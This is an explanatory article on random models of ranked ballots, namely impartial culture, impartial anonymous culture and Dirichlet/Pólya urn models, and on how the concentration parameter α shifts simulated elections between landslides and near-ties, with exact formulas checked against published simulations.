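# Impartial culture and Dirichlet ballot models: how the concentration parameter moves elections between landslides and near-ties

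## What is a random model of ranked ballots?

A random model of ranked ballots generates artificial elections at random. On a ranked ballot, the voter ranks the candidates from most to least liked, and the model determines how many voters choose each order. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, run voting rules on thousands of these elections to see how the rules behave. The best-known model is impartial culture, in which each voter picks an order independently, with all orders equally likely. It is one extreme of a larger family, the symmetric Dirichlet models, which have one adjustable number, the concentration parameter α. When α is close to zero, nearly all voters agree and one candidate wins by a landslide. When α is very large, every order gets almost the same number of votes and the candidates nearly tie. How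 often a voting rule fails in a simulation can depend on the α that the researcher chose.

### Why researchers generate elections

One worked example is enough to prove that a voting rule can fail. Eğecioğlu and Giritligil (2013) point out in *The Impartial, Anonymous, and Neutral Culture Model* that the likelihood of failure is also of interest, and estimating it requires a probability model. Szufa (2024), in *Map of Elections*, gives the example of the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every rival one against one. Theory separates voting rules that always elect such a candidate from those that sometimes do not, but it puts a rule that misses the Condorcet winner only in a few bizarre elections in the same class as one that does so all the time. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams asked long ago whether the serious flaws of ranked voting "are sufficiently rare as to cause no practical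 concern", and *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions* takes that passage as its starting point.

A failure rate is defined over a population of elections, and there are too few real elections to serve as one. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, assembled ballot data from 325 Australian, 1,128 Scottish and 401 American elections. Only 185 contests in their datasets had exactly three candidates, even counting a version of the Scottish data that keeps one candidate per party. A failure that occurs in one election in a hundred would be expected about twice in 185. They enlarged the sample by eliminating candidates from the bigger contests until three remained, but this left more ballots that rank only one of the remaining candidates.

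Most researchers therefore simulate elections. In *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, Plassmann and Tideman (2014) estimated the frequency of ten anomalies under 14 voting rules, using a model meant to reproduce the distribution of real elections. Few simulations are designed so carefully to be realistic. For *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) reviewed papers published since 2010 in three large artificial intelligence conference series. They found 211 experiments with ranked ballots, of which 62.3% used only synthetic data. Impartial culture appeared in 54.6% of the papers. Boehmer and colleagues consider it highly unrealistic but largely accept it as a common benchmark, because it has no parameters, so everyone who uses it draws from the same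 distribution.

### Rankings and profiles

A ranking is a strict order of all the candidates. With m candidates there are K = m! rankings, so three candidates A, B and C give six: A>B>C, A>C>B, B>A>C, B>C>A, C>A>B and C>B>A. A profile is the list of how many voters cast each one. McCune and Wilson use this profile of 19 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
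| 8 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

Nobody casts A>C>B or B>A>C, so those two counts are zero.

Instant runoff voting (IRV), the rule that Americans usually mean by "ranked-choice voting", starts by counting first choices. B has 8, A has 6 and C has 5. No candidate has the 10 needed for a majority, so IRV eliminates C, who has the fewest, and passes each of C's ballots to the next candidate on it. Four go to A and one goes to B, so A wins 10 to 9.

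A head-to-head comparison counts how many ballots rank each of two candidates above the other, regardless of where the third is ranked. A beats B by 10 to 9, the same count as in IRV's last round, and B beats C by 14 to 5. But C, the candidate IRV eliminated first, beats A, the IRV winner, by 13 to 6. The majorities therefore form a cycle in which no candidate beats both others, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. A also comes last on the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second. B has 23 points, C has 18 and A has 16.

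### The ballot simplex

Dividing each count by the number of voters turns a profile into six shares. With the rankings in the order above, the 19-voter example becomes (6/19, 0, 0, 8/19, 4/19, 1/19). The ballot simplex is the set of all lists of six non-negative shares that add up to 1. Any five shares determine the sixth, so the simplex has five dimensions and can't be drawn accurately. The two-candidate case is easier to picture because there are only two rankings, and the simplex is a line segment with everyone preferring A at one end, everyone preferring B at the other, and an even split in the middle. The three-candidate simplex has six corners, one per ranking, as the documentation of VoteKit, a Python package for simulating ranked elections, explains. Each corner represents a profile in which all voters cast the same ballot, and the centre represents one in which each ranking has a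 sixth of the voters.

The simplex is useful because questions about elections become questions about its regions. If p₁ to p₆ are the shares, A's first-choice share is p₁ + p₂, because two rankings put A on top, and A has a majority of first choices wherever p₁ + p₂ exceeds one half. A beats B head to head wherever p₁ + p₂ + p₅ exceeds one half, since C>A>B also places A above B. A random model spreads probability over the simplex, and for a large electorate the frequency of an event is the probability of its region.

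### The Dirichlet density

The symmetric Dirichlet distribution spreads probability with the density

f(p₁, …, p₆) = [Γ(6α) / Γ(α)⁶] × p₁^(α−1) × p₂^(α−1) × … × p₆^(α−1), for α > 0.

The bracket is a constant that makes the total probability 1, and Γ is the gamma function, a continuous extension of the factorial. The shape depends only on the product of the six shares, which is raised to the power α − 1. The product itself is largest at the centre, where all shares are equal, and falls to zero as any share vanishes.

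At α = 1 the exponent is zero, so every factor equals 1 and the density is uniform over the simplex. When α is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the density has a single peak at the centre and falls to zero at the boundary. The peak narrows as α grows. When α is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the density is lowest at the centre and increases without limit towards the boundary, where one or more rankings have almost no supporters. As α approaches zero, the probability concentrates at the corners.

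Comparing two points of the simplex shows how strongly α affects the density. At the centre, all six rankings have an equal share of voters. At the other point, one ranking has 90% of voters and the remaining five have 2% each. The product of the shares is about 7,440 times larger at the centre, so the density there is about 7,440^(α−1) times the density at the lopsided point. At α = 2 the centre is about 7,440 times as dense, at α = 1 the two points are equally dense, and at α = 1/2 the lopsided point is about 86 times as dense. These values of α are ordinary settings. According to the VoteKit documentation, members of MGGG, the research group behind the package, have used 1/2 as their small value and 2 as their big one.

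The distribution is symmetric across all six rankings, which is a stronger condition than symmetry between the candidates. The rankings are just unrelated labels, so A>B>C is no closer to A>C>B than to its exact reverse, C>B>A. A spatial model, by contrast, places voters and candidates on a line, and each voter ranks the candidates by distance. If B stands between A and C, no voter can rank B last, so two of the six rankings never occur. The Dirichlet family has no such ideological structure at any value of α.

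### Drawing an election in two stages

To produce an election with n voters, the model first draws one point (p₁, …, p₆) from the Dirichlet distribution. A computer can do this by drawing six independent numbers from a gamma distribution with shape α and dividing each by their total. The model then draws n ballots independently, choosing ranking 1 with probability p₁, ranking 2 with probability p₂, and so on. Counting the ballots for each ranking gives the profile. In *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, McCune and Wilson (2025) used VoteKit's implementation to generate 100,000 profiles at each of many values of α.

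The table shows illustrative profiles of 1,000 voters in three parts of the range of α. Another draw at the same α would give different numbers. The first profile is invented. The second is also invented, but its six counts are the average sizes of the largest share, the second largest and so on when the density is flat, assigned to the rankings arbitrarily. The third is a sample that VoteKit's *Visualizing Ballots* prints for impartial culture.

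| Ranking | α near 0 (illustration) | α = 1 (illustration) | Very large α (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A>B>C | 0 | 61 | 161 |
| A>C>B | 1 | 408 | 162 |
| B>A>C | 968 | 158 | 154 |
| B>C>A | 0 | 28 | 171 |
| C>A>B | 0 | 103 | 163 |
| C>B>A | 31 | 242 | 189 |
| First choices (A, B, C) | 1, 968, 31 | 469, 186, 345 | 323, 325, 352 |

In the first profile, B has nearly all the votes, and any sensible rule elects B. The second has a clear leader without a majority, though a majority would not have been surprising at α = 1. In the third, 29 votes separate the strongest candidate from the weakest.

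### Impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture

Two models in this family are older than the practice of varying α. Under impartial culture (IC), which Georges-Théodule Guilbaud introduced in 1952, each voter independently picks one of the K rankings with equal probability. Under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), every profile of a given size is equally likely. The Dirichlet model approaches IC as α goes to infinity and is the same as IAC when α = 1. Software cannot set α to infinity, so VoteKit uses 10²⁰ instead.

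A "profile", as Eğecioğlu and Giritligil use the word, records which voter cast which ballot. They call the bare counts an "anonymous profile", while *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) calls them a "voting situation". IC makes all profiles equally likely, whereas IAC makes all anonymous profiles equally likely. With two voters and three candidates, there are 6 × 6 = 36 profiles, and the voters agree in 6 of them, so under IC they agree with probability 1/6. There are only 21 anonymous profiles, 6 in which both voters cast the same ranking and 15 in which they cast different ones, so under IAC they agree with probability 6/21, or 2/7.

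### One set of shares for the whole electorate

Why should two voters who never meet agree more often than chance? They draw their ballots from the same shares. VoteKit's *Ballot Generators* describes the order of operations for IAC: the program picks one vector of support at random and then generates the ballots from it. If that vector happens to favour B>A>C, it does so for every voter in the election. An observer who saw the first ballot would have learned something about the vector, and so something about the second ballot. (The urn model, in which each ranking drawn goes back with extra copies of itself, produces the same dependence by another route.)

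If a program instead drew a new vector for each voter, α would have no effect. Each share averages one sixth by symmetry, whatever α is, so each voter would cast each ranking with probability one sixth, independently of everyone else. This is exactly impartial culture. For the same reason, nobody can infer α from single ballots taken from separate elections, since every ranking is equally likely on those ballots at every α. The parameter controls only how much voters within one election resemble each other.

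The size of the electorate affects only the sampling noise added in the second stage. If the true shares are all one sixth, each count among 1,000 voters typically differs from its expected value by about 12 ballots, or 1.2 percentage points. With a million voters, the typical difference is about 0.04 points. Variation from the first stage does not average out, because the model draws the shares once however many people vote. At α = 1, an election with a million voters can therefore be just as lopsided as one with a thousand. Under IC the shares are always equal, so sampling noise is the only source of difference between the candidates, and their percentages get closer as the electorate grows. McCune and Wilson ran their 2025 simulations with 1,001 voters and repeated them with 601, 2,003 and 3,901, and the estimated probabilities hardly changed.

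## How does one parameter connect unanimity with impartial culture?

The urn model produces ballots one at a time, and each ballot changes the odds for the next. The urn starts with K balls, one for each ranking. The first voter draws a ball at random, casts the ranking on it, and returns the ball together with 1/α copies of itself. Each later voter does the same with the enlarged urn. When α is small, each draw adds many copies, so the first few ballots largely decide the rest.

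Suppose there are three candidates and α = 1/2, so that each drawn ball goes back with two extra copies. The first voter draws B>A>C with probability 1/6. The urn now holds eight balls, three of them B>A>C, so the second voter draws the same ranking with probability 3/8. The urn then holds ten balls, only one of which is C>B>A, and the third voter draws it with probability 1/10. The sequence has probability 1/6 × 3/8 × 1/10 = 1/160. If the C>B>A voter had gone first, the probability would have been 1/6 × 1/8 × 3/10, which is also 1/160.

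*On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) explains why the order of the ballots doesn't affect their joint probability. The total number of balls in the urn depends only on how many people have voted, and the number of balls for a ranking depends only on how often voters have already drawn it. Reordering the ballots therefore only rearranges the numerators over the same denominators in the product of the probabilities.

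The number of copies need not be whole. At α = 2 each ball goes back with half a copy, which makes sense if the balls are weights. Multiplying every weight by α gives an equivalent urn that starts with α balls per ranking and gains one ball after each draw. If i people have voted and k of them cast a particular ranking, the next voter casts it with probability

(α + k) / (A + i), where A = Kα is the total concentration.

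Equivalently, with probability A/(A + i), the voter picks one of the K rankings at random, and otherwise copies the ballot of a randomly chosen earlier voter. *Urn Models*, part of the documentation for the Python election-sampling package prefsampling, also describes the urn as a mixture of fresh draws and copies. The sum of A/(A + i) over all voters is the expected number of fresh draws, which *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) uses to bound the number of different rankings in an election. With three candidates and α = 1, about 31 of 1,000 voters make a fresh draw, and the rest copy an earlier voter.

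### The probability of a profile

Let R(x, k) stand for the product x(x + 1)(x + 2)…(x + k − 1), with R(x, 0) = 1. A ranking that n₁ voters cast contributes the factors α, α + 1, and so on up to α + n₁ − 1, which is R(α, n₁). The denominators multiply to R(A, n). Because the order is irrelevant, the probability of a profile is the probability of one sequence times the number of sequences that produce it. For three candidates this is

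P(n₁, …, n₆) = [n! / (n₁! × … × n₆!)] × [R(α, n₁) × … × R(α, n₆)] / R(6α, n).

This is the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution. For the profile with two B>A>C voters and one C>B>A voter, the first bracket is 3, so the probability is 3/160.

The two-stage draw leads to the same formula. Once the model has drawn the shares p₁ to p₆, the profile has probability n!/(n₁! × … × n₆!) × p₁^n₁ × … × p₆^n₆. The next step is to average this over the Dirichlet density. Multiplying by the density raises each exponent by α − 1, so p₁ now has the exponent α + n₁ − 1. That is the shape of another Dirichlet density, with parameters α + n₁ to α + n₆, so its integral is already known. The average is

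[n! / (n₁! × … × n₆!)] × [Γ(6α) / Γ(6α + n)] × [Γ(α + n₁) / Γ(α)] × … × [Γ(α + n₆) / Γ(α)].

Since Γ(x + k)/Γ(x) = R(x, k), this equals the urn formula. Each profile therefore has the same probability under both procedures, for any number of voters.

Pritchard and Wilson (2017), in *Multi-District Preference Modelling*, describe the connection through a single long run of draws, in which the proportions in the urn converge to a random limit with a Dirichlet distribution. Given that limit, the draws are independent. With two parties and one starting voter each, the limiting vote share x is uniform between 0 and 1. With two starting voters each, its density is proportional to x(1 − x), which peaks at an even split.

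The urn can be interpreted as social influence, with new voters imitating existing ones, but the two-stage draw involves no imitation. Both produce the same distribution of profiles, so even when the urn model fits well, we can't tell from ballot counts whether voters copied one another or responded to something they had in common, such as the same news.

### The three special cases

At α = 1, R(1, n₁) is n₁!, and likewise for the other rankings. These factorials cancel those in the first bracket, leaving n!/R(6, n), which doesn't depend on how the voters divide among the rankings. So every profile is equally likely, which is the impartial anonymous culture model. With 19 voters, each profile has probability 1 in 42,504.

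As α grows without limit, the copies shrink to nothing. The chance (α + k)/(6α + i) approaches 1/6 whatever k and i are, so earlier ballots stop mattering and the voters become independent. This is impartial culture. The profile formula becomes n!/(n₁! × … × n₆!) divided by 6ⁿ. The numerator counts the ways of handing out the ballots to named voters, and as Gehrlein and Fishburn, in *Condorcet's Paradox and Anonymous Preference Profiles*, point out, that number is enormous for even profiles and tiny for lopsided ones. The difference is already large with 19 voters:

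| Profile | Probability under IAC | Probability under IC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 voters for A>B>C, 3 for each other ranking | 1 in 42,504 | 1 in 935 |
| 6 for A>B>C, 8 for B>C>A, 4 for C>A>B, 1 for C>B>A | 1 in 42,504 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| All 19 for A>B>C | 1 in 42,504 | 1 in 609 trillion |

As α approaches 0, the number of copies grows without bound. After the first draw, practically every ball in the urn carries the first voter's ranking, so everyone else casts it too. The probability that all n voters agree is the product of (α + i)/(6α + i) for i from 1 to n − 1, and each factor tends to 1. In a large electorate, the product approaches 1 slowly. Among 1,000 voters, the probability of unanimity is about 3% at α = 0.1, 69% at α = 0.01 and 96% at α = 0.001.

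McCune and Wilson correctly describe the low end of the range as a landslide for a single candidate. In the limit, the voters also agree on second and third place. Candidate A could win every first choice with half the voters casting A>B>C and half casting A>C>B, but this profile is exactly as likely as an even split between A>B>C and C>B>A, in which A and C tie. The probability of each profile approaches zero as α does. When a second ranking appears at small α, it is equally likely to be any of the other five, only one of which has the same first choice.

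### How alike two voters are

The first voter's ballot raises the weight of its ranking from α to α + 1, out of a new total of Kα + 1. The chance that the second voter casts the same ranking is therefore

(α + 1) / (Kα + 1).

In the two-stage draw, two voters choose the same ranking with probability p₁² + … + p₆², given the shares. *Social homogeneity and Condorcet's paradox* (Fishburn and Gehrlein, 1980) used this sum to measure homogeneity. Its average over the Dirichlet distribution is (α + 1)/(6α + 1). The sum treats all disagreements alike, however similar the two rankings are. Gehrlein and Fishburn had earlier called a similar sum, the squares of the ballot counts, a crude measure for this reason. But the measure suits the Dirichlet family well, because that family also ignores resemblances between rankings.

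Part of this agreement is luck, because two independent voters also match one time in K. The correlation removes the luck. Score each voter 1 for casting A>B>C and 0 otherwise. Both score 1 with probability (1/K) × (α + 1)/(A + 1). Subtracting 1/K², the value for independent voters, gives the covariance, and dividing that by the variance of one voter's score, (1/K)(1 − 1/K), gives

correlation = 1 / (A + 1).

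This is also the probability that the second voter copies the first instead of choosing independently. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* gives the example of K copies per draw, which means α = 1/K and A = 1, so the correlation is exactly one half. The paper puts the chance of two identical ballots at roughly 50%. With three candidates it is 7/12, or 58%, and it falls towards 50% as the number of rankings grows, because independent choices match less often.

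| Three candidates | A | Chance that two voters agree | Correlation | Expected fresh draws among 1,000 voters | Standard deviation of one ranking's count among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0.6 | 68.8% | 0.625 | 5 | 295 |
| α = 1 (IAC) | 6 | 28.6% | 0.143 | 31 | 141 |
| α = 10 | 60 | 18.0% | 0.016 | 173 | 49 |
| α → ∞ (IC) | ∞ | 16.7% | 0 | 1,000 | 12 |

At α = 10, two voters agree barely more often than under impartial culture (IC), but the count for a ranking has four times its IC standard deviation, because small correlations add up over an electorate. The variance of a count is its IC value multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)/(A + 1), so an α that closely approximates IC for a committee of ten may be far from it for a city. With 1,000 voters, α must reach about 17,000 before the variance is within 1% of the IC value, and with a million voters it must reach about 17 million. VoteKit's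 setting of 10²⁰ is large enough for any real electorate.

The correlation is never negative, so impartial culture is the least homogeneous member of the family. No value of α can model voters who tend to avoid one another's rankings and so divide more evenly among the six rankings than they would by choosing independently at random.

### The difference between IC and IAC

At every α, a single voter holds each of the six rankings with probability 1/6, so each voter's ranking, taken alone, is as uniform under IAC as under IC. In the urn, this is clear for the first voter, and it holds for every later voter because reordering the ballots doesn't change any of the probabilities.

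The models differ in how much we can infer about one ballot from another. Suppose the first ten voters all cast A>B>C. The probability that the eleventh does too is still 1/6 under IC, but 11/16 under IAC.

Even if each voter had a suitably chosen set of odds, IAC might not be a model of independent voters, because Gehrlein and Fishburn showed by counting that such voters can't reproduce every distribution over profiles. With two voters and three rankings there are six profiles, so a distribution has five free probabilities, but two independent voters supply only four.

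IAC is one of the distributions that independent voters cannot produce, as an example with two voters and six rankings shows. Suppose the first voter picks rankings r and s with probabilities uᵣ and uₛ, and the second independently picks them with probabilities vᵣ and vₛ. IAC gives each of the 21 profiles probability 1/21, so uᵣvᵣ = 1/21 and uₛvₛ = 1/21. The profile with one ballot of each kind has probability uᵣvₛ + uₛvᵣ, which must also equal 1/21. But the product of those two terms is (1/21)², so their sum is at least 2/21.

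### Origins of the family

Impartial culture began as a way of counting cases. In *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, Guilbaud (1952) wanted to know whether the Condorcet paradox was exceptional and thought that documented examples could not validly indicate how often it occurs. Guilbaud therefore listed the possibilities. Each of three voters may hold any of six opinions, which makes 216 cases, 12 of which are cycles. A footnote describes the equivalent game, in which each throw of a die represents one voter's opinion.

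Guilbaud offered these figures as a baseline, not as a description of how people vote. If cycles occurred much more often over a long run of observations, that would suggest a specific cause. Guilbaud calls independence between successive draws "a rather unrealistic hypothesis" earlier in the same paper, when discussing the errors of jurors. Monjardet writes in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper* that English-speaking scholars cited Guilbaud's paper mainly for one formula, the limiting probability of a cycle among three options, which Guilbaud had barely explained.

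Two decades later, Kuga and Nagatani weighted all anonymous profiles equally in *Voter Antagonism and the Paradox of Voting* (1974) to study how conflict between voters affects the paradox, as Gehrlein and Fishburn report. In 1976 Gehrlein and Fishburn compared the two assumptions and derived exact formulas for the new one. They defended it by arguing that in many real contests the interested parties are blocs, each with its own ranking, and the uncertainty is about the blocs' sizes. This argument supports using anonymous profiles more strongly than it supports making them all equally likely, since uncertainty about a bloc's size can take many forms.

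Florian Eggenberger and György Pólya published the urn model in 1923, and researchers have used it to model contagion. In *Paradox of voting under an urn model*, Berg (1985) applied it to voting, with an adjustable homogeneity parameter that yields previously studied models at particular values. Berg also derived the Dirichlet family for large committees and related the parameter to existing measures of similarity among voters. Two assumptions that had seemed like rivals were now settings of one model, so researchers could also study the values in between. In *Note sur le calcul de la probabilité des paradoxes du vote*, Berg and Lepelley (1992) reviewed the main probability models then in use.

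Later authors have often kept the urn but measured its strength by the number of copies. In *Drawing a Map of Elections*, for instance, α = 0 gives impartial culture and infinite α gives unanimity, the reverse of the Dirichlet convention. Others, including Stensholt (1999) in *Beta distributions in a simplex and impartial anonymous cultures*, worked directly on the simplex. The beta distribution is the Dirichlet distribution for two categories, so it describes the share of one ranking when the rest are grouped together. With three candidates and Dirichlet parameter α, that beta distribution has parameters α and 5α.

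## How often does a candidate win a majority or a landslide?

A candidate with more than half of the first choices wins under instant runoff voting before any ballots transfer. That candidate also beats every rival head to head, so the Condorcet paradox cannot occur. The reinforcement paradox that McCune and Wilson study, in which a losing candidate would have won in each of two groups that together make up the electorate, is also impossible. These failures can therefore occur only when no candidate has a majority, and α determines how often that happens in a simulation. With three candidates, the proportion of elections without a majority candidate has an exact formula.

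### From six rankings to three first-choice shares

When a computer draws the ranking shares from six gamma numbers with shape α, candidate A's first-choice share is the sum of the numbers for A>B>C and A>C>B, divided by the total of all six. Lin (2016) explains in *On The Dirichlet Distribution* that the sum of independent gamma numbers on the same scale is another gamma number, whose shape is the sum of the original shapes. Each candidate's pair therefore sums to a gamma number with shape 2α, so the three first-choice shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (2α, 2α, 2α).

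The same argument gives the distribution of one candidate's share. B and C together account for four rankings, whose gamma numbers add up to one with shape 4α. A's share x therefore follows the beta distribution Beta(2α, 4α), with density proportional to

x^(2α−1) × (1 − x)^(4α−1).

The urn leads to the same result. If we sort its contents by first choice, each candidate starts with a weight of 2α. After i people have voted and k of them have put A first, the next voter puts A first with probability (2α + k)/(6α + i).

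A's share averages one third at every α. By Lin's variance formula, its standard deviation is √(2/9)/√(6α + 1), which is 37 percentage points at α = 0.1, 18 points at α = 1 and 6 points at α = 10.

Because the parameter doubles, the density over first-choice shares is flat at α = 1/2, while the density over ranking shares is flat at α = 1. At α = 1 the first-choice shares follow Dir(2, 2, 2), which has a higher density near even splits than near lopsided ones. Every profile is equally likely, but more profiles produce an even split of first choices than a lopsided one. With 1,001 voters, for example, A has all the first choices in 1,002 profiles, which differ only in how many voters rank B second. The candidates have 334, 334 and 333 first choices in 335 × 335 × 334 profiles, or about 37 million.

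### The probability that nobody has a majority

Two candidates can't both have more than half of the first choices, so the three candidates' chances of a majority simply add up. In a large electorate,

P(no majority) = 1 − 3 × P(Beta(2α, 4α) > 1/2).

At α = 1/2, the probability that no candidate has a majority is 1/4. The first-choice shares are uniformly distributed over a triangle whose corners represent all first choices going to A, to B or to C. The points where a given candidate has exactly half the first choices lie on a line joining the midpoints of two sides. The three such lines divide the triangle into four equal smaller triangles. A different candidate has a majority in each corner triangle, and no candidate has one in the middle triangle.

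For other multiples of 1/2, we can find the probability by counting. When a and b are whole numbers, Beta(a, b) is the distribution of the a-th smallest of a + b − 1 points scattered uniformly between 0 and 1. That point is above 1/2 exactly when fewer than a of the points are below 1/2. Each point is equally likely to fall on either side, so the probability equals the chance of getting fewer than a heads in a + b − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Incomplete beta-function* gives the general formula as a finite sum, and NIST's *Incomplete Beta Functions* gives the equivalent binomial form.

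For Beta(2α, 4α), this means fewer than 2α heads in 6α − 1 tosses:

- At α = 1/2 there are two tosses, and the chance of no heads is 1/4. Three times this is 3/4, which leaves 1/4, as in the triangle.
- At α = 1 there are five tosses. At most one head comes up in 1 + 5 = 6 of the 32 possible sequences, a probability of 3/16. Three times this is 9/16, which leaves 7/16.
- At α = 2 there are eleven tosses. At most three heads come up in 1 + 11 + 55 + 165 = 232 of the 2,048 sequences, a probability of 29/256. Three times this is 87/256, which leaves 169/256.

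The chance that no candidate wins a majority is thus 25% at α = 1/2, 44% at α = 1 and 66% at α = 2. The finite sum doesn't apply when 2α isn't a whole number, as at α = 0.1, but a computer can evaluate the beta distribution directly.

McCune and Wilson also report 7/16 for IAC. For other finite values of α, they write that they know of no comparable exact technique for studying the reinforcement paradox, and they use simulation. The majority question is easier because it depends on only one first-choice share, while the paradox depends on several ranking shares at once.

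They also give an exact probability of 145/256, or about 57%, that no candidate wins a majority when voters may choose to rank just one candidate. This option adds three ballot types, for a total of nine, and the model makes all divisions of the electorate among them equally likely. Each candidate is now first on three types instead of two, so the first-choice shares follow Dir(3, 3, 3), the same distribution that complete ballots give at α = 1.5. Majorities become rarer in this model only because there are more ways to put each candidate first, so the increase from 44% to 57% is not evidence that voters who rank only one candidate make elections more competitive.

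α needs the same kind of adjustment when it describes candidates instead of rankings. VoteKit also offers models that draw the candidates' strengths from a Dirichlet distribution. In its Plackett-Luce model with a single bloc of voters, each voter picks a first choice with probabilities equal to those strengths. With three candidates, the first-choice shares in a large electorate therefore follow Dir(α, α, α). At α = 1, a candidate wins a majority in 75% of elections under this model, compared with 56% when α = 1 applies to the six rankings.

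### How the formula compares with simulations

McCune and Wilson also counted how many of their 100,000 simulated elections at each α had no majority candidate. The table compares their counts with exact probabilities for a very large electorate and for the 1,001 voters in their simulations.

| α | No majority, large electorate | No majority, 1,001 voters | McCune and Wilson's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
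| 0.1 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 24.9% | 24.0% |
| 1 | 43.8% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| 1.5 | 56.6% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 65.6% | 65.8% |
| 2.5 | 73.1% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 78.5% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.5% |

The finite electorate makes majorities slightly more common, by at most about half a percentage point at these values of α. A candidate's underlying share is more likely to be just below 50% than just above it, so sampling noise moves more candidates above 50% than below it.

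The simulations agree with the exact values to within 0.4 points except at α = 0.5, where the exact value is easy to check by counting. At that value, all 502,503 ways of dividing 1,001 first choices among three candidates are equally likely, and in 125,250 of them nobody has more than 500 votes. So 100,000 simulated elections should include about 24,925 without a majority, but McCune and Wilson report 24,024. The shortfall of 901 is more than six times the typical random variation in such a count, which is about 137. The cause may be a misprint, since changing one digit would give 24,924, but a fault in the simulation could also explain it. The discrepancy is too small to affect the overall pattern.

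Majorities almost disappear at larger values of α. McCune and Wilson found 52 majority candidates in 100,000 elections at α = 20 and three at α = 30. They found none under impartial culture, where a candidate would need 501 first choices from 1,001 voters to win a majority. That is 167 more than the expected 334, or about 11 standard deviations.

At the other end of the range, where α is small, elections without a majority become rare. With three candidates, the leader falls short of half only if the third candidate's share is larger than the gap between the first two. When α is small, the third candidate usually has almost no votes, so even a fairly close contest between the other two often produces a majority. As α approaches zero, the probability of no majority becomes proportional to α², so halving a very small α cuts that probability to about a quarter.

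### Why landslides disappear sooner

McCune and Wilson illustrate small α with profiles in which one candidate has more than 800 of the 1,001 first choices. A landslide here similarly means more than 80% of first choices. Only one candidate can reach that level, so the probability is

P(landslide) = 3 × P(Beta(2α, 4α) > 0.8).

At α = 1/2, the chance that some candidate gets more than 80% is again a share of the triangle's area. The region where A has more than 80% is a small triangle with sides one fifth as long as those of the whole, so it covers 1/25 of the area, and the three corners together cover 3/25, or 12%. For larger multiples of 1/2, the coin argument still works, but each toss now comes up heads with probability 0.8. At α = 1, the chance of at most one head in five tosses is 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00672, and three times this is about 2%. At α = 2, the result is 0.07%, or roughly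 one election in 1,400. At α = 0.1, numerical evaluation gives 61%.

As α rises, the chance of a majority falls much more slowly than the chance of a landslide. Between α = 0.5 and α = 2, the chance of a majority falls by slightly more than half, from 75% to 34%, while the chance of a landslide falls by a factor of 170. The share of majority winners who win by a landslide is 63% at α = 0.1, 16% at α = 0.5, 3.6% at α = 1 and 0.2% at α = 2.

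The density of a candidate's share shows why. It is proportional to

[x(1 − x)²]^(2α) / [x(1 − x)].

Only the first bracket has an exponent that depends on α. The bracket equals 4/27 at an even one-third share, 1/8 at one half and 4/125 at 80%, so it is 0.84 times as large at one half as at one third, and 0.22 times as large at 80%. Raising α by 1 adds 2 to the exponent. Relative to the density at one third, the density at one half therefore falls to 71% of its previous value, and the density at 80% falls to less than 5%. A candidate can win a bare majority with a share moderately above one third, but a landslide requires the other four rankings to share less than a fifth of the electorate.

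### What a typical election looks like

The next table lists the first-choice shares of the leading, second and last candidates in a large electorate, averaged over many elections. Shares in individual elections vary widely when α is small.

| α | Average shares, from first to last | Chance of a majority | Chance of a landslide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82%, 16%, 2% | 96% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 75% | 12% |
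| 1 | 54%, 30%, 16% | 56% | 2% |
| 2 | 48%, 32%, 20% | 34% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 40%, 33%, 27% | 1.3% | about 1 in 130 trillion |

At α = 0.1, an election usually has an overwhelming favourite, and in half of the draws the leader has at least 87% of first choices. The leader's supporters also tend to agree on their second choice, because the split between the two rankings that put a candidate first follows Beta(α, α), whatever the candidate's total. At α = 0.1, there is an 81% chance that more than nine in ten of a candidate's supporters have the same second choice, compared with 20% at α = 1.

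At α = 0.5 one candidate normally has a comfortable majority, but all divisions of the first choices are equally likely, so a three-way contest is as likely as any other result covering the same area of the triangle. At α = 1 a majority winner is only slightly more likely than not, and the last-place candidate has enough votes for their transfers to matter. At α = 2 the leader usually needs transfers to win an instant runoff. By α = 10 all three candidates are normally serious contenders, and each candidate's supporters split fairly evenly on their second choice.

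Close races occur at small α, but they seldom involve all three candidates. *Dirichlet draws are sparse with high probability* (Telgarsky, 2013) proves that when the parameter is small and there are many categories, most shares in a draw are tiny. With n categories and a parameter of 1/n, at most 6 ln(n) categories have a share of 1/n or more, with probability at least 1 − 1/n. This bound is no help with six rankings, because 6 ln(6) is nearly 11, which is more than the number of rankings. For three candidates, however, the chance of a three-way close race can be calculated directly from the distribution of first-choice shares.

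Suppose the top two candidates are level and the third has a share c. Each leader then has (1 − c)/2, and the relative likelihood of different values of c is

c^(2α−1) × (1 − c)^(4α−2), for c below one third.

At α = 0.1, the third candidate has less than 2% of first choices in half of such ties and less than 5% in 62% of them. The electorate in these ties has split into two large blocs, each usually made up mostly of voters with the same complete ranking. At α = 1, the third candidate's median share in such ties is 21%, so the two leaders have a little under 40% each.

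## How often is an election nearly tied?

When nobody has a majority of first choices, a head-to-head comparison between the last two candidates decides an IRV election. A near-tie here is a head-to-head margin under one percentage point, so the winner has less than 50.5%. Under impartial culture (IC), the frequency of near-ties depends only on the size of the electorate, while at ordinary values of α it hardly depends on the electorate's size.

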